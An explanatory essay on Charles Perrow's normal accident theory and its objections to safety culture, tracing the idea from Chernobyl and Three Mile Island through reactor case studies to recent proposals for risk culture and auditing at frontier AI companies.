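# Normal accident theory and its case against safety culture as a remedy, from nuclear plants to frontier AI

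## Safety culture as a remedy, and the objection to it

Normal accident theory is a sociological account of why certain technologies occasionally fail disastrously, however careful the people in charge of them are. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed it from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999). A normal accident, or system accident, happens when the structure of a system allows several failures, often small ones, to interact in a way nobody expected. The theory casts doubt on safety culture, a very popular remedy for accidents that aims to improve the attitudes and habits of the organization that had one. Safety culture began in the nuclear industry, spread to railways, hospitals and other fields, and has recently reached the companies that build the most capable AI models, reviving the old disagreement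 about what it can achieve.

### Where the phrase came from

Safety culture is an organization's shared attitudes, norms and habits about risk, such as whether a technician who notices something odd stops and reports it, and whether the manager welcomes the report. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), coined the phrase in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster but did not define it precisely. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), INSAG acknowledged that there was no consensus on the meaning and defined it as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensures that safety issues get the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, still reports no universal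 definition and lists among the candidates one from 1990, "the way we do things around here".

The Chernobyl case shows how flexible the idea of safety culture was from the start. INSAG's 1986 report relied on Soviet experts, who had blamed the operators almost entirely at a meeting in Vienna that August. By 1992, when the IAEA published *The Chernobyl Accident*, INSAG knew of a defect that the Soviet experts had left out. The control rods had graphite sections, so inserting a fully withdrawn rod to shut the reactor down could at first speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers had noticed this at the Ignalina plant in 1983, but the restrictions that the chief engineering organization then promised were never imposed. Some of the operators' supposed violations also turned out to have broken no rule. INSAG therefore shifted its emphasis towards the reactor's design and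 the weakness of Soviet regulation. But it still traced the accident to deficient safety culture, which it now found in the design, operating and regulatory bodies.

This stretched the term a good deal. A badly designed control rod is hardware, and if the failure to fix it counts as a failure of culture, it becomes hard to name an accident that culture did not cause. A defender of the concept could correctly reply that somebody decided to leave the rods alone. This helps explain why people on both sides can see the same accident as confirming their case.

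### What the remedy consists of

INSAG's 1991 report describes what an organization with a good safety culture does. The company gives all staff a written safety policy that puts safety above production and project schedules where they conflict. Senior managers review safety regularly, talk about it often and put it on the board's agenda. Training covers the consequences of mistakes as well as technical skills, and rewards do not depend on output alone. Managers treat errors mainly as something to learn from, because overly harsh sanctions teach people to hide their mistakes, but they still discipline gross negligence. The person at the control panel should have a questioning attitude, and the report lists questions for them to ask, including "Do I understand the task?", "What can go wrong?" and "What do I do if a fault occurs?"

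Attitudes are hard to inspect, so a culture remedy also needs some way of measuring them. INSAG looked for visible signs and appended long lists of questions for organizations to ask themselves. It had expected every operator to respond to the general advice with "But this is what we do already". The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) added measures of behaviour, attitudes and beliefs, and an early example of what people now call a maturity ladder. An organization at the bottom treats safety as a matter of complying with regulations imposed from outside. In the middle stage, good safety performance becomes one of its own goals, and at the top it believes that performance can always improve. The IAEA offered these stages for self-diagnosis and warned that a single organization might show features of all of them at once.

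INSAG's definition of safety culture covers structure as well as attitudes, and its requirements go beyond exhortation. They include adequate staffing, internal safety units that report to senior management, and regulators with enough money and power to work without interference. Some of these change who has the authority to stop whom, and a critic of safety culture might welcome them. But the requirements mostly leave the plant itself alone. The 1991 report starts from the premise that any problem at a nuclear plant, apart from acts of God, originates in some way in human error. The premise is not exactly false, since designers are human too, but a reader who starts from it will tend to look to people for the remedy.

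### How the idea reached AI developers

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of safety culture to AI companies with little change in *Organizational Risks*, a chapter of a longer survey of catastrophic AI risks. Readers of Perrow may find the chapter odd, because it accepts much of his argument and still recommends safety culture. It cites him for the view that accidents are inevitable in complex systems, adds that engineers understand deep learning far less well than they understand reactors, and concludes that developers should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. It then calls safety culture one of the most important human factors and recommends a "questioning attitude", a phrase from the nuclear industry. Its models are high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technologies for long periods with almost no serious failures, though it warns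 that their practices are no panacea. The practical advice at the end draws on both traditions. The chapter recommends a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that answers to the board, and outside "red teams" that look for flaws. It also recommends staged release, in which a developer widens access to a system step by step, and loose coupling, which makes a fault in one part less likely to spread.

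The same chapter contains a short fictional story titled "Weak Safety Culture". A company's chief risk officer warns that the safeguards are too weak for the next model, but the other executives disagree and the officer reluctantly signs off. When the officer repeats the warning for a larger model, the chief executive replies that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, bound by a non-disparagement agreement, and terrorists later use the new model to steal government secrets. The story is a fair picture of bad culture, but it supports a structural diagnosis about as well as a cultural one, because the risk officer already has the attitudes that a culture programme tries to instil but lacks the authority to stop the project.

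The European Union then gave the idea some official standing in its 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for the companies that sign it to foster a healthy risk culture. Most of the examples given of such a culture would have been familiar to the manager of a nuclear plant in 1991. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mentions periodic notices to staff about the whistleblower policy and room to challenge decisions internally. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the example set by senior leaders, incentives against excessive risk-taking, and reporting channels that staff use and managers respond to.

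*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks in which twelve companies set out how they will manage severe risks. Its criteria included tone from the top, risk culture and speak-up culture. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for risk culture, and the best scored 75 percent. For speak-up culture, four scored 75 percent or higher and six scored zero. These scores should be read with some caution, because a zero may mean only that the company's framework didn't mention the subject. Culture also counts for only a tenth of the score in the section that covers audit and board oversight.

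Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors examine safety culture inside frontier AI developers, the companies that train and deploy the most capable general-purpose models. They use the maturity ladder. Its lowest level is a "pathological" culture, which responds to problems with blame and denial. Above that are reactive, bureaucratic and proactive cultures, and the highest level is a "generative" culture, which they equate with high reliability. Auditors would check whether a company looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident, as well as whether it has written policies. The ladder is in a footnote, and culture is only one part of the proposed audits, which also cover models, computing hardware and decision-making. Because culture changes slowly, they suggest a deep assessment once or twice a year. Only their "high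 assurance" audits would review safety culture across all of a company's functions. Those audits require an engagement of several years, and Brundage and colleagues thought they might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

### The structural objection

The objection is that better attitudes can't make up for the design of some systems. In these systems, the parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and nobody can follow at the time (interactive complexity), and there is no slack between the parts, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Even well-trained, conscientious people will occasionally meet a combination of failures that no one imagined. They will act sensibly on what their instruments show and may make matters worse. A better attitude would not give them the information or time they lack. On Perrow's account, a major accident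 therefore becomes more probable as the years pass, whatever the organization does to increase safety. The people who could redesign or abandon the system are also seldom the ones whose habits a culture programme sets out to correct.

There are two separate arguments here. The first is about how the technology is structured, and it would hold even if the owners had the best intentions. The second is about power: who decides which risks to run, who gains from running them, and who takes the blame afterwards. Either problem can occur without the other. A reckless owner can run a simple plant badly, and a patient owner with no deadline can still have a plant too intricate for anyone to understand in an emergency. The two problems also call for different structural remedies. The natural response to the first is decoupling, or adding slack or barriers so that a failure stays local. The second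 requires giving somebody outside the chain of command the ability to say no.

Critics of safety culture also treat three claims of different strength as one. The strongest is that culture has no effect on safety, and there is some evidence against it. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed children's hospitals in the United States and compared their answers with an index of serious harm to patients. In the 25 organizations they analysed, a higher safety-culture score was associated with less harm (an odds ratio of 0.63, where 1 would mean no association, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.95). The overall score for high-reliability practice showed no clear association. The study is small, using only about a quarter of the 95 sites invited, and it cannot rule out that respondents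 at hospitals with less harm simply rated their culture more highly. Hospital-acquired harms are also fairly common and mostly affect one person at a time. The result therefore makes "no effect" hard to defend for everyday harm, but it provides little evidence about the rare catastrophes Perrow was writing about.

A more careful claim is that culture lowers the risk but cannot eliminate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster every year, and that a better culture cuts this to 1 in 2,000. Over 25 years, the expected number of disasters falls from ten to five. That is a large improvement. The dispute is over whether more of the same effort could keep reducing the number, as the top rung of the IAEA's ladder implies, or whether the design of the plants sets a minimum. The severity of the remaining disasters also matters.

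Recent writing on AI mostly makes a similar claim, but about authority rather than plant design. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, describe culture as a frame that permits safe action but does not carry it out. A good culture lets a junior pilot override a senior one, but the override holds only if the organization has already decided to accept the short-term loss. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that an AI company can complete all its safety processes and still drift towards failure, even if nobody acts in bad faith, because each release that goes well makes the next one easier to approve. They still consider a strong internal safety culture necessary, but call for independent outside oversight to make it work.

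The displacement claim is that talk of culture crowds out better remedies. Money and attention go to surveys and training instead of redesign, and an inquiry can stop at a finding of "poor culture" before anyone asks why the system tolerated so little error. This could be true even if culture works as well as its advocates hope. The nuclear documents contain hints of it. The IAEA suggested in 1998 that investment in safety culture could benefit facilities designed to earlier standards, which is sensible advice but also the substitution a critic would worry about. However, INSAG, in the 1986 report that coined the phrase, also recommended designs as invulnerable as possible to operator error, and Soviet engineers did modify the Chernobyl-type reactors afterwards. Establishing displacement would require showing that organizations put off changes they would otherwise have made, and evidence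 of that is hard to find.

The dispute is over how much risk safety culture leaves behind and whether talk of culture displaces better remedies; hardly anyone needs to argue that attitudes make no difference. In his normal accident theory, Perrow argues that complexity and tight coupling cause accidents despite good intentions, so some systems need a different design and a few may not be worth having. He also argues that elites have the power to choose the risks, and that findings of operator error protect those elites. High-reliability theorists cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control as proof that organizations can run dangerous systems almost without failure, and they credit culture with part of that success. System engineers, most prominently Nancy Leveson, treat safety as a property of how people design and control a whole system, and think both camps have been asking the wrong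 question.

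## The normal accident position: why complexity and tight coupling defeat good intentions

Perrow wrote a paper on the Three Mile Island accident for the presidential commission that investigated it, and published the argument in 1981 as *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*. The engineering details matter because his claim is about what competent people in the control room could have known from one minute to the next.

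### The accident, step by step

The reactor had two separate circuits of water. Water in the primary circuit, kept liquid by high pressure, carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where it boiled the water of the secondary circuit to make steam for the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary circuit stopped. A leak of perhaps a cupful of water in the equipment that purified the secondary water had probably stopped them by setting off a false control signal. The turbine shut down automatically and emergency pumps started, as they should have. But the valves on the emergency lines were closed, probably since a test two days earlier, so no water got through. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running, but a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown the closed valves, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed.

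With nothing carrying the heat away, pressure in the primary circuit rose. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, although its fuel kept giving off heat, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 20 minutes, and about a third of the reactor's cooling water escaped. The valve's light on the control panel showed only whether the signal to close had been sent, so the operators had no direct way to see that the valve was still open.

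The operators could check the valve indirectly, because escaping steam heats the drain pipe beyond it. But the valve had been leaking for weeks, so a hot pipe no longer meant much. They read about 230°F from the display, while the computer printout, running more than an hour late, recorded 285°F. Perrow thinks the higher figure would have led them to act differently. He suspects they misread the display because the true number did not fit what they believed was happening.

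As the pressure fell, the high-pressure injection system came on and pumped in cold water, the right response to a leak. But the operators now had two contradictory readings. Low pressure in the primary circuit suggested that it was losing water, while the high and rising level in the pressurizer, a surge tank attached to the circuit, suggested that it had too much. No instrument measured the water in the core itself. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the core's vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge had seemed unnecessary. The staff relied instead on the pressurizer level, which was misleading because water in the core was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer.

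The operators had learned to avoid a full pressurizer. The tank normally holds a cushion of steam that absorbs shocks, and without that cushion a pressure surge can break pipes. They therefore cut the water injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone. The main coolant pumps then began to vibrate, and the operators turned them off. Over a hundred alarms had sounded by then, and the control room had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

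About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what was wrong. More than half of the core melted, but the containment building held. The NRC puts the average radiation dose to the 2 million people in the area at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

### Could the operators have known?

Perrow calls the accident unpreventable and incomprehensible to the people in it. His best evidence is the operators' decision to cut the injection, which they had to make before they could know what kind of leak they had. Some experts at the reactor's manufacturer shared their fear of overfilling the pressurizer. After the accident, the manufacturer told plants to keep the injection running. Several months later, another plant followed the new instructions, which proved dangerous there, and the manufacturer moved back towards the old ones. It is hard to call the operators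 careless when the experts went on to make the opposite mistake.

Still, "incomprehensible" is too strong if it means beyond human understanding. A newcomer diagnosed the fault, and in 1977 operators at the similar Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had closed a stuck valve of the same kind after about 20 minutes, although that reactor was running at only 9 percent power. The manufacturer and the regulator had also disregarded several warnings that operators needed clearer instructions for such an event. It is more defensible to say that the accident made no sense to people who had already formed a reasonable but mistaken picture of it, and that they stayed confused until it was too late for understanding to help.

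A second difficulty is that Three Mile Island may not fit Perrow's own description of a normal accident. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) describes one as an accident in which everyone tries very hard to play safe, but his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* concedes that people at all levels of the company running the plant did not seem to have tried very hard. He replies that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. That may be right, but an accident at a carelessly run plant can't show what would have happened at a careful one, so the case for inevitability has to rest on the general theory.

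### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in unplanned and obscure ways. Perrow calls the opposite kind of interaction linear. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he gives the example of a crane about to drop its load on a boiler. Nobody planned this, but the crane operator can see exactly what will happen, so the interaction is still linear. An interaction can also be complex if designers intended it but it happens so rarely that people have forgotten about it.

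Many parts or advanced technology alone do not make a system complex in this sense. Perrow counts universities as complex, but building F-16 fighter planes is linear, though difficult. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since most interactions in any system are linear. He suggests that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in systems prone to system accidents, compared with 99 percent elsewhere.

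He judges a system's complexity by whether unrelated equipment sits close together, whether several components depend on one shared connection, and whether there are feedback loops or controls that affect one another. He also considers whether operators must infer the state of the system from indirect readings, how well anyone understands the process, and how easily one part or person can replace another. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* shows how much damage proximity alone can do. It scraped a submerged wreck in the Mississippi, and the crew felt only a slight jar, but the gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and leaked past a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. No designer had connected the cargo to the engine, but only the pump room separated them.

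The tests for tight coupling, or the lack of slack between parts, are fairly practical:

- Can the process wait while somebody thinks?
- Can its steps happen in a different order?
- Is there another way to reach the same result?
- Are there spare supplies, equipment and staff?
- Can people improvise buffers and substitutes, or must they rely on those that the designers provided?

Three Mile Island was very tightly coupled even for a nuclear plant. Perrow reports that its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, while other firms' designs allowed 15 or 30. But coupling is a matter of degree too, and the staff later kept the core cool with two pumps that weren't designed for the job. One failed quickly, but the other ran for days.

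Perrow put the two properties together in a chart, with coupling on one axis and interactions on the other. The examples below are his.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Post office | University |

When part of a dam fails, the damage spreads at once, but everyone understands what is happening. In a university, people are always affecting one another in unexpected ways, but the harm is usually small because another teacher can take the class or the dean can reverse a decision. A post office has little of either problem. A nuclear plant has both, and Perrow expects system accidents in this corner of the chart.

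Perrow distinguishes system accidents from component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences unfold as the designers anticipated. Both kinds start with a failed part, but in a system accident even properly trained operators could not have anticipated how the failures would interact. Perrow thought system accidents were a small minority even at nuclear plants. American plants were filing about 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. He estimated that a tenth of these were serious enough to count as accidents and that 5 to 10 percent of the accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents. The rest were component failures, which he regards as preventable, so his theory allows that better training and management could prevent many accidents.

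The chart is less precise than it looks, because it can be hard to tell how tightly coupled a system is until something breaks. For example, the publisher of the 1999 edition says Perrow considered the year 2000 computer problem the "quintessential" normal accident of the time. When the date arrived there were many failures, but they stayed isolated. Perrow credited the enormous repair effort, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

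### Who should decide in an emergency?

To prepare its people for the unexpected, an organization has to decide who may act on their own judgment in an emergency. Perrow argues that there is no good answer for a system that is both complex and tightly coupled.

In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly and one operator's actions immediately change the situation facing another. Only people at the top of the organization can see the whole system, so they should decide on the responses and operators should carry them out without improvising. In a complex system, however, the procedures will sometimes be wrong, and the people closest to the equipment should be free to depart from them because they are best placed to notice. A dam can do well with central control and a university with local judgment, but a nuclear plant is both tightly coupled and complex, so its operators need to obey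 at once and also think for themselves, possibly in the same minute. Perrow considers it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" to organize for both.

The injection decision at Three Mile Island fits this description well. The rule against filling the pressurizer was sensible, and the crew damaged the core by following it. A crew with more freedom might have left the injection on, but on another night the same freedom could have led it to burst the pipes. A safety-culture programme can encourage staff to follow procedures strictly or to question them, but staff can't learn from it which of the two a particular emergency requires.

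This is probably the more original of Perrow's two arguments against organizational cures, but it is less conclusive than it first seems. It assumes that an organization must decide in advance who has authority, but high-reliability theorists say they have watched crews shift authority as conditions change. Perrow also found that risky systems were usually too centralized, because designers and managers like to keep power at the top. If so, many organizations could improve by giving operators more discretion, even though they would never reach an ideal arrangement. Perrow saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the system less efficient.

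### Safety devices that cause accidents

His other argument concerns backups, the engineer's usual precaution. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. Two independent pumps will both fail only once in 10,000 times. But suppose also that once in 1,000 times a single event, such as a fire or a mistake by the mechanic who services both, disables the two together. The chance of losing both is then about 1.1 in 1,000, which is 11 times as high, and adding a third pump exposed to the same event barely lowers it. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause.

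Backups can also create shared causes of failure. Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who concluded that potential common-mode failures came from the complexity that engineers added to their designs, often to prevent common-mode failures. A new device needs its own power, sensors and maintenance, and each of these is another way for a failure to spread.

The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island was a safety improvement, added because the same valve had failed once before, when the control room had no easy way to tell whether it was open. During the accident, the light gave the operators a reason to be confident that the valve was closed when it was open. Perrow counts the light's failure as one of the four failures that made up the accident.

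At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, which was cooled by liquid sodium, a device meant to limit the effects of a meltdown caused a partial one. According to *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016), someone worried late in the design that a melted core might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the nuclear reaction. Engineers therefore added metal guides to spread out the molten material, and covered them with thin zirconium liners to resist the heat. Two of the six liners came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them upwards. In October 1966 two fuel assemblies partly melted because a liner had blocked about 97 percent of their coolant. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) takes that figure from later calculations and experiments. The owners decided that the guides served no useful safety function and removed them before restarting the reactor.

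The Fermi accident shows that a safety device can start an accident, but not that such devices make plants more dangerous overall. To show that, one would also have to count the accidents they prevent. Perrow classes Fermi as a component failure accident, though one that illustrates how complex and tightly coupled reactors are. Lochbaum's lesson, which any advocate of safety culture would welcome, is that the designers should have asked what would happen if a liner broke loose. In the months before the meltdown, the staff also saw unusually high temperatures and suspected faulty instruments. Leveson objects that backups are only one of the ways engineers make systems safe.

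In his 1981 article, Perrow accepts that backups and training prevent some accidents and limit others, but argues that the complexity of such systems eventually defeats every control. The redundancy argument is strongest as a reason to expect diminishing returns, since each added safeguard has fewer accidents left to prevent and adds some risk of its own.

### What "inevitable" means

Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because the character of the system makes them bound to happen, even if they are rare. He compares them to death: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

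A simple calculation makes this more exact. Perrow does not present it, and the figures are invented. Let *p* be the chance that one system has a disastrous accident in a given year, and assume that *p* stays constant and that accidents are independent of one another. The chance of at least one accident in *N* system-years is then

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If the 400 imaginary plants in the earlier example run for ten years, *N* is 4,000. If *p* is 0.001, the chance of at least one disaster is about 98 percent. If a better culture cuts *p* tenfold, to 0.0001, the chance falls to about 33 percent. But if there were ten times as many plants, or they ran for ten times as long, the chance would return to 98 percent.

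Any system with a constant accident risk above zero will have an accident if people run it for long enough. This part of the argument is only arithmetic, and it applies equally to dams and buses. The President's Commission made a similar point without using Perrow's theory. It found that, given the probability a 1974 government study had assigned to such accidents, the industry should have expected one within the roughly 400 reactor-years that American plants had completed.

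The theory adds the claim that culture cannot reduce *p* below some floor. If that floor is 0.0005, even the best culture leaves at least an 86 percent chance of a disaster over 4,000 system-years, and the chance approaches certainty as the years go on. Without a floor, disaster need not be inevitable. If *p* started at 0.001 for the 400 plants and continued learning halved it every year, the chance of a disaster ever happening would be only about 55 percent.

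There is some reason to believe in such a floor, because parts can combine in so many ways. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 parts, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000, and the accident at Three Mile Island took a combination of four failures. Nobody can test or rehearse every combination. Training in the nuclear industry at the time covered the accidents that designers had anticipated, which usually had one main cause. It left out accidents with multiple failures because, as Perrow notes, their number was nearly limitless.

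Counting pairs exaggerates the problem, however, because most parts of a plant can't affect one another. The count also doesn't measure how probable or harmful each combination is, or give a value for the floor. But it does show why design matters so much, since engineers can remove most of the possible pairs by changing the design, which no change in staff attitudes could do. If they divide the 1,000 parts into ten sealed modules of 100, there are 49,500 possible pairs inside the modules and 45 between modules, about a tenth of the original number.

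### Abandoning some systems and restructuring others

Perrow based his policy on the claim that some accidents are unavoidable, together with a judgment about what is at stake. In 1984 he ranked technologies by their potential for catastrophe and by how hard it would be to do without them. He would abandon those that had great catastrophic potential and were easy to do without, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict a middle group that included some marine transport and DNA research. He would tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, air traffic control and mining.

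Chemical plants are also complex and tightly coupled, so a system's place on the accident chart does not settle whether it should exist. That also depends heavily on the drawbacks of the alternatives, and the case for abandoning nuclear power is open to challenge on this point. Perrow was writing about accidents and left out the harm that fossil fuels do in normal operation through greenhouse gases and toxic fumes. Someone who counts that harm against closing reactors could accept everything he says about system accidents and still want to keep the reactors running.

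For systems worth keeping, Perrow (1999), in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, proposes a structural remedy: breaking them into units joined by monitored links. He accepts that this is less efficient. His favourite precedent is air traffic control, where rules on separation and narrow routes put more slack between aircraft. He also sees no engineering need to store spent fuel in pools on top of reactors, where a power failure could set it off. Dangerous plants could move away from cities, and their owners could bear the full cost of accidents.

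Perrow's view of nuclear power wavered a little. His encyclopedia entry says people may eventually find ways to make the plants highly reliable. But Perrow (2011), writing after Fukushima, repeated that some systems are too dangerous to exist, though he agreed that regulation, design, training and "mindfulness" can always do more. A year later he listed existing nuclear plants among the systems that should close because they could not be broken into modules.

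Perrow did not think the industry had been forced into its dangerous designs. American power companies took a compact reactor from the navy and, for economies of scale, enlarged it to a size he considered unsafe. Canada's CANDU reactors were reportedly safer and more forgiving of mistakes, but they were far less efficient.

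## The power argument: elites, operator error and systems that induce error

Perrow's second argument is about why anyone chose less safe reactors, if power companies could have bought safer ones. The people who choose a hazardous design seldom have to operate it, and after an accident they usually have considerable influence over the official explanation.

### Why designers neglect the operator

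In *Organizational Context of Human Factors*, a study for the US Navy's research office, Perrow (1982) asked why designers so often ignored human factors engineers, who specialize in fitting equipment to the people who use it. Much of their advice was elementary, such as giving two identical side-by-side systems the same control layout and putting key safety devices within the operator's reach. Perrow doubted that designers were ignorant or contemptuous of such advice. Engineers respond to what top managers reward, and top managers could insist on usable equipment if they wanted it. He therefore asked who suffers from a bad design.

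Poor equipment design mostly affects the operators. The designer will probably never learn how well the equipment works. Senior managers hear little about the problems, perhaps after they have awarded the next contract, and everyone tends to discount the operators' complaints as self-serving. Years pass between specification and delivery, and naval officers in procurement changed posts every two or three years, so whoever approved a design had often left before anyone used it. Buyers are also drawn more to speed and power than to easy maintenance.

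Engineering training has the same effect. To a designer, a good system is new, compact, cheap to build and easy to divide among subcontractors. Operators want proven equipment that they can reach and repair, controls they can tell apart, and information about the whole system as well as its parts. Off-the-shelf gauges save money, but they are identical and so easy to confuse. On one moon flight, ground controllers gave out dangerously wrong readings three times because three identical clocks stood close together.

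The worst of Perrow's examples is a steam plant that the navy put in about 100 ships. It doubled the steam pressure to 1,200 pounds per square inch, and no human factors engineers took part in the design. A leak was almost undetectable and could kill a sailor who walked past it. Perrow heard that crews held a stick with a long rag in front of them, so that the steam would cut the rag first. Six people ran the plant across four decks, and one of them served as a messenger because the loudspeakers were hard to hear over the machinery. Some valves had the wrong labels, and some gauges could be read only with a ladder and a flashlight. There were 37 serious boiler explosions in five years, though no deaths. An admiral later agreed to recommend that the designers of the next fleet consider using the navy's human factors group, which could spare eight people for a programme worth several billion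 dollars.

Boeing did much better with its 767 airliner, where a sizeable human factors team worked on the flight deck from the start. Even so, a navigation radio arrived in nearly final form with knobs that only the stronger half of men, or the strongest quarter of women, could turn. The designers rejected the complaint, then the strength test. They gave way after a specialist measured the knobs on three earlier Boeing aircraft and formally presented the figures. By then Boeing had ordered the equipment, and people there estimated that the mistake cost about half a million dollars.

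Perrow admitted that most of this analysis was conjecture and that he knew of no systematic evidence, or even good case studies. He had also looked mainly at systems whose design had gone wrong. The examples show that the mechanism exists, but not how common it is.

Some of Perrow's remedies are structural, such as requiring a human factors engineer to sign off designs, or letting operators report anonymously on equipment after delivery. Several others aim at attitudes. He advised top managers to learn the names of human factors specialists, mention them in casual conversation and send promising designers to work with them for a while. He was evidently willing to change an organization's culture, provided the change began at the top.

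### What "operator error" protects

Human factors engineers were also handicapped because they spoke up for operators in organizations where most people believed that operators caused the failures. Perrow thought investigators usually blamed operator error for one of two reasons. Either no equipment had broken, so they assumed a person must have been at fault, or they believed that a sophisticated design is safer than a simple one, which left only the operators to blame. He preferred to call many of these mistakes "forced errors", a term from tennis, because the equipment had pushed people into them.

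A finding of operator error is convenient for whoever chose the equipment. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, quote Perrow's 1984 explanation that blaming the design would mean shutting down and refitting plants, and blaming management would threaten the people in charge. Blaming the operators leaves everything in place apart from some extra training. Dekker and Nyce also describe two Boeing 737 crashes in which the manufacturer's representatives insisted that the pilots had pushed the wrong rudder pedal. The rudder's power-control units turned out to need a very expensive fix, and such crashes then stopped.

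Perrow recounts in his 1981 article that Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor, blamed the operators outright, and Britain's energy secretary spoke of "stupid errors". The President's Commission found fault with everyone but named the operators' actions as the major cause. Consultants from the Essex Corporation, working for the NRC, attributed the same mistakes to the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. The Commission and the consultants differed mainly in how far back they traced the causes.

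Perrow also noticed that the record of errors is biased against operators. They sometimes get a better result by departing from a procedure, but nobody investigates a shift on which nothing went wrong. Suppose operators ignore a bad procedure on 1,000 shifts and have two accidents, then follow it on another 1,000 and have four. Ignoring the procedure halves the risk, but an investigator who sees only the accidents will find two cases in which operators broke the rules and none in which breaking them helped. Operators know this, and according to Perrow, an operator may follow a rule she knows does not fit the situation because doing so creates a legal record that will protect her.

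People favour one cause over another for reasons besides self-interest. *An AcciMap of the Esso Australia Gas Plant Explosion* (Hopkins, 2003) identifies three principles by which the parties to a Royal Commission selected causes for an accident at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria: self-interest, legal liability and the prevention of further accidents. An investigator who cares only about prevention might still concentrate on the operators, if their behaviour seemed the easiest thing to change. Perrow thought it seldom was, because people are harder to change than machines.

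### The labels that owners prefer

An owner also has an interest in how an accident is classified, because the label affects who pays and whether the system keeps running. In 1981 Perrow described three labels besides his own.

The best label for an accident, from the owner's point of view, is "unique". A unique accident is a freak event, such as a giant earthquake, or both pilots of an airliner having heart attacks at once. No reasonable precaution would have prevented it, so nobody is liable, and it is too rare to worry about. Perrow was suspicious of the label. A US Air Force bomber flying straight at a nuclear plant in Michigan once crashed two miles short of it. A direct hit would have looked like a freak event, but pilots from the nearby base routinely ignored their superiors' warnings and flew near the plant at 1,000 feet.

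If calling an accident "unique" is implausible, the owner can call it "discrete", meaning that one part or one person failed and the fault won't recur. This concedes some liability, but not much, since everyone accepts that things occasionally fail. More importantly, nobody needs to abandon the system, which is supposedly safer after the repair. Babcock & Wilcox took this position two months after Three Mile Island, arguing that a single valve had failed and that the event would have been trivial if the operators had followed the correct procedures. The company left out the other equipment failures and the fact that its own experts had shared the operators' fears.

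Owners try to avoid the label "calculated risk", because someone who knew of a danger and accepted it is plainly liable. Perrow found this category messy, because in a sense people calculate every known risk, but they can't calculate the many unknown ones. Some cases are fairly clear, though. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission judged the risk of running without a backup system for emergency shutdown too high for future nuclear plants, and required them to have one. But it accepted the same risk in existing plants and any that it licensed in the next four years, because adding the system to them would cost too much.

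Perrow expected owners to dislike his label, "normal accident", even more. By using it, they would admit liability and concede that another disaster was coming. However, owners would reject the label just as firmly if it were false, so their resistance is no evidence for his theory. A shrewd owner might even find the label useful, since it suggests that nobody could have prevented the accident and so no manager is to blame. Perrow would have to answer that the owners are responsible for choosing to run such a system.

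### Why aviation learns and shipping does not

These pressures affect industries differently. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow called marine shipping an error-inducing system, one arranged so that errors are likely and little is done to remove their causes. Civil aviation is his main example of the opposite, an error-avoiding system. Both industries move expensive vehicles along crowded routes in bad weather, so he looked for an explanation in how they are organized.

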